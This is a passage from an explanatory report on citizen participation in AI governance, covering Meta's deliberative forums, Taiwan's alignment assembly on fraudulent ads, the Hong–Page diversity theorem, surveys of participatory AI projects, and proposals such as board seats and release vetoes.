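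| Use them if the user knows and can delete them (% in favour) | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Remind users with every reply that they are talking to a bot (% in favour) | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Allow friendly companionship only, not romance (% in favour) | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

After the discussions, people objected more to secret uses of their data but were less keen on constant reminders. A company that relied on an ordinary survey might have overestimated the demand for reminders. Some differences between countries remained. After the discussions, 65% of Brazilians but only 32% of Germans wanted chatbots to use people's online activity to personalise their replies, almost the same gap as before. A company with one product for the whole world could not follow both countries' preferences.

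Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative of their countries. They weighted the results by age, gender and education, but people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably differ from the rest of the population in other ways. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, roughly the share of all Americans who had heard of ChatGPT that March. The comparison group can't show whether the participants were representative, because its members had also said they were interested.

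The share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact, rose from 34% to about 50%, so about half still did not know. People can judge whether a chatbot should keep old conversations without knowing this, but judging whether a new model is safe to release would take far more preparation than one weekend.

### What Meta did with the answers

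Participants in Meta's forum had only advisory power, because Meta never promised to follow the results. According to *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), the forum was meant to complement advice from experts and other interested groups.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with influencing notifications to users, the company's approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default style, but describes these changes only in general terms. Meta says an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds, with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries, played a direct role in its decision to add "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public virtual spaces.

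Meta accurately reports an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it, but support was higher in all four countries when users could also see and delete their history. A chatbot that remembers its users is also commercially attractive, so participants were approving something Meta had good reason to want. Cases where participants wanted a limit are a better test of the forum's influence.

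Between 73% and 78% of them wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship only. In August 2025, according to Global News, Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A letter from Senator Markey's office says that Meta called the passage an error, but that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had reportedly approved it. The forum had asked about users in general, not children, and the people who wrote the rules may never have seen its results. But nothing obliged them to look at the results or explain why they had departed from them.

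Meta held a second forum on generative AI in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants preferred AI agents adapted to their own culture over standardised ones, but it lists no product changes. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta had promised to publish more about how it used the results, and the lab would call past participants to tell them what Meta had done. These promises address a weakness, since participants can hardly hold a company to its word if they never hear what it decided.

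The most important recent panel involved several companies. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. If all six companies adopted the same recommendation, none would lose customers to the other five by following it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not partners, and one of the panel's two main questions, where users see the most value in agents, was close to market research.

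### Taiwan's alignment assemblies

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Collective Intelligence Project's programme of "alignment assemblies" in 2023. Its best-known assembly met online in March 2024 to discuss AI and the reliability of information on the internet. Taiwanese social media were full of fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to make celebrities appear to recommend investments.

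The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers to roughly match the population. They met in video rooms of about ten on the same Stanford platform that Meta used. Random texts reach people who would never join a polling firm's panel, but those who reply to a government message about AI are still volunteers.

The participants discussed what platforms and the government should do, including whether a platform should pay when a user loses money to an advertisement whose buyer it never identified. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has said that more than 85% of participants supported the main measures. That figure covers only their views at the end, so it cannot show how much the discussion changed them.

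In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms, including Facebook, to verify who is behind an advertisement. A platform that fails in its duties can share liability for the victims' losses. A panel that advised a government therefore contributed to a rule that binds Meta, whereas Meta could reverse anything that came out of the panels it consulted itself.

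It is uncertain how much the assembly influenced the law. Taiwan had already tightened its rules on online investment advertisements in 2023, so the government was probably moving in the same direction anyway. The participants had no vote on the law, and ministers could have ignored them. Like the campaigners who wrote to the attorneys general about OpenAI, they were consulted by officials who had power and were already interested.

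The subject also suited a panel because almost anyone can recognise the harm in a fake advertisement, and the remedy concerned how platforms do business. The assembly did not have to decide what data to train a model on or whether a lab should release it.

### Can a mixed group beat the experts?

Supporters of citizens' panels often claim that including ordinary people produces better decisions as well as fairer ones. Many cite a mathematical result from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

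Hong and Page simulated people searching for the best solution to a problem. The possible solutions form a ring, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher has three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. The searcher looks ahead by each of these lengths, moves if the value there is higher, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, the next searcher starts where the last one stopped.

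An example shows why variety helps. Suppose five neighbouring solutions have the values 10, 40, 30, 20 and 60. A searcher who looks one and two places ahead moves from 10 to 40 and gets stuck, because the next two values are lower. A second searcher who does the same gets stuck there too. Someone who looks three places ahead from the 40 finds the 60, even if they usually do worse alone.

In one simulation, ten randomly chosen searchers averaged about 94.5, while the ten best individual searchers averaged about 92.6. The best searchers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

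Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which in simplified form needs these conditions:

- Every searcher recognises a better solution and never moves to a worse one.
- No searcher can always find the best solution alone.
- Wherever the search is stuck below the best solution, at least one kind of searcher can improve on it.
- The groups are large, and come from a very much larger pool of searchers.

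If these conditions hold, a random group will almost certainly do better than a group of the same size made up of the best individuals.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result in *Democratic Reason* (2013) to defend democracy. She argued that nobody can know in advance which point of view a political problem will require. Including many people is therefore safer, because a larger group will usually contain more ways of thinking. When there are too many people for a real discussion, a lottery can choose who takes part.

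The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial. In a large enough pool, the "best" group consists of copies of the single best searcher, who sometimes gets stuck. The random group contains every kind of searcher, and the third condition guarantees that one of them can always make progress. The proof therefore compares one person's method with everyone's methods combined. Thompson concluded that nothing useful about real groups of people can be learned from it.

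She is right about the theorem, which cannot show that 450 residents will judge AI better than 450 engineers. The simulation is more informative because it shows how individually excellent people can all miss the same thing, as the labs apparently did in their 2026 accidents. But its random group consists of competent searchers, so the simulation supports adding people with other backgrounds to a group of experts more than replacing the experts.

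A panel would benefit in this way only under demanding conditions. Its members need a common standard of success, which they may have for fraud but not for erotica, and enough knowledge to recognise an improvement. They also have to think differently, which a balance of ages and regions does not guarantee. They must be free to propose solutions as well. Meta's participants instead rated 38 proposals that others had written, so Hong and Page's result lends little support to that kind of forum.

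A panel's size matters for the same reason. If one person in 20 has the experience that a problem requires, a room of ten has a 40% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40), and a panel of 100 has a better than 99% chance. Across 45 rooms of ten, about 18 would include someone with that experience, but people in the other 27 would hear about it only if the organisers passed ideas between rooms. A lottery is more useful when nobody knows what experience is missing. A developer who does know can invite the right people, as Google's researchers did when they recruited a curator.

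### Where participation happens

Large panels are a small part of participatory AI. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 projects, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian work, and recorded the stages at which outsiders took part. Many involved them at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
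| Collecting data | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

Communities led 39 of the projects. Mushkani classed only three, about 2% of the total, as co-governance, in which outsiders and an institution govern a system together.

Mushkani warns that these figures describe the collection, not the whole field. The searches were mainly in English and German, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects. To be included, a project also had to document some way for people to influence decisions. This requirement probably excluded many ordinary consultations and makes participation look more powerful than it usually is.

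*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. Only eight of the projects involved people to help shape the system's scope and purpose. Most participation took place after the researchers had settled both. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, such as its goals, and none let them decide against using AI.

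The projects' leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 cases, and only three projects involved community members from start to finish. In interviews, researchers blamed short deadlines, funding and managers' targets. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought that was better than nothing.

In Mushkani's study, 65% of projects involved people in defining the problem, while only 10% of those in Delgado's set out to let people shape the system's purpose. These findings seem to conflict partly because the samples differ. Researchers who publish a paper about an AI system have usually decided to build one, whereas a community that starts its own project defines the problem itself. The studies also measured different things. People can attend the meeting that defines a problem without changing the definition, as the union representatives in the Örebro repair shop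 found.

Outsiders rarely influence the model itself. They took part in training in about 12% of the mapped projects, and could influence the model in 10% of those that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Involving them is technically possible, however. In Mushkani (2026), *The urban right to AI*, 30 community organisations in Montréal helped adapt an image generator over two years so that its pictures of streets and squares reflected what they meant by an inclusive public space. Residents then compared its pictures with the original model's. The organisations' work had made a difference, as residents preferred the adapted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, but they were neutral in 1,100, more than half of the total.

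### The legibility trap

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) offers one explanation of why public bodies consult people so often and change so little. It builds on the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify society into categories they can administer. A public body has to prove that it consulted people, so it counts meetings, sorts comments under headings it has usually chosen before anyone speaks, and files a report. A complaint about data security fits under one of these headings, but a demand not to build the system at all does not. The body can then truthfully report that it listened, even though the strongest objection played no part in the decision. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and stress that it can happen even when every official acts in good faith.

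Researchers examined 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials introduced software in 2016 that scores families for the risk of child abuse or neglect when someone calls a hotline. The county reported six meetings about the project with "the community". The participants it named were mainly staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions affected families taking part. Participants discussed who owned the data, but the official record contains no discussion of whether it was fair to treat signs of poverty as signs of danger.

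The same case shows what practitioners can add. One study found that the software alone would have produced a 20% disparity in how often the county investigated calls about Black and white children. Call workers reduced the disparity to 9% by looking at each family's circumstances and allowing for the software's faults.

Detroit's police began using facial recognition under a 2017 contract they had signed without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents spoke at several hearings. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted to extend the contract. In 2021 it passed a law requiring a hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police themselves define.

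Oakland, California, gave residents more power. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions:

- The law made refusal possible before any particular proposal came up.
- The commission was independent of the police.
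- The police had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- The police had to report on it every year.

Even so, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents they had asked for.

This argument also explains much about company panels. Meta's forum found that 78% of Americans would accept chatbot memory under certain conditions, but participants who thought Meta should not build such a chatbot had no proposal to vote for.

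The evidence is narrower than the theory because it comes from documents, which record what officials wrote down but not what they heard or considered. Pandey and Saxena also tend to treat a rejected demand as one the institution failed to hear. Detroit's councillors did hear Petty, and one answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool. An elected council may weigh both sides and still decide against the protesters, and a system in which the best-organised group always won would not be more democratic. The theory is also hard to disprove if a failure in Allegheny confirms it and a partial success in Oakland shows that the trap has moved elsewhere. To their credit, Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a public AI system in which good co-design alone, without outside legal authority, made officials accountable, though they found no such system.

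### Five ways to give people more power

Proposals for stronger participation differ mainly in what happens when an institution disagrees with the people it has consulted.

**Required consultation** forces an institution to ask people for their views. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani wants cities to build residents' participation into the way they buy and supervise AI systems. A city council could require this of its own departments and make it a condition of contracts. The requirement would cover only systems the city pays for, and the legibility trap suggests that officials could hold every required meeting without changing their plans.

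**A duty to answer** makes ignoring people more awkward. Pandey and Saxena would require agencies to publish dissenting testimony, including demands not to deploy a system, and to correct any failure to respond properly. A legislature could place the same duty on AI companies. OpenAI did some of this voluntarily after its worldwide survey. A well-written refusal would satisfy the law, but outsiders could at least judge the reasons.

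**A seat on the board** gives people a vote on the company's plans, including what it builds. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that Congress never passed, would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of American companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The other directors could still outvote the ones employees elected. Employees also have interests of their own, as OpenAI's staff showed when they backed Altman in 2023. Congress could reserve seats for artists or residents instead, but it would have to decide who votes to fill those seats.

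Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give a federal regulator **a veto over the release** of AI models. Oakland's elected council has a similar veto over surveillance technology, and a residents' commission only advises it. A citizens' panel could advise an AI regulator in the same way. To act in time, its members would need training before a decision came up, and some would have to agree to keep information about models' dangerous abilities secret. The main risk is that an overcautious regulator would block useful models while developers in other countries carried on.

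**Community ownership** does not require persuading a company. Suresh and colleagues propose it for their shared layer, and Te Hiku Media already controls its own speech tools. It needs funding, but no one has to impose it. Its main weakness is still that it depends on someone else's foundation model.

| Proposal | Power it gives | Proposer | Who could impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
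| Required consultation | A hearing | Mushkani | City councils, for systems they buy | Officials can listen and change nothing |
| Duty to answer | A hearing and a public reason | Pandey and Saxena | Legislatures and city councils | A polite refusal is enough |
| Board seats | A minority vote | Warren, for employees | Congress | The majority can outvote them |
| Veto over release | The power to block | Schiff, for a regulator | Congress | May block useful models, and stops at the border |
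| Community ownership | Control of the community's own system | Suresh and colleagues | Nobody, but it needs a funder | Depends on someone else's foundation model |

Few of these proposals would affect decisions about training data. A board seat could, but it would help illustrators only if at least one director cared about them. A duty to answer could cover training data if the law required developers to consult before collecting it. Illustrators would then get a public explanation but no right to refuse.

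The proposals also work better together. A panel with a veto but no staff would depend on the lab's own account of its model, as Oakland's volunteers depended on the police for documents. Ten full-time investigators at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year. A levy on developers could easily cover that, but the developers would have to have no say in whom the panel hired.
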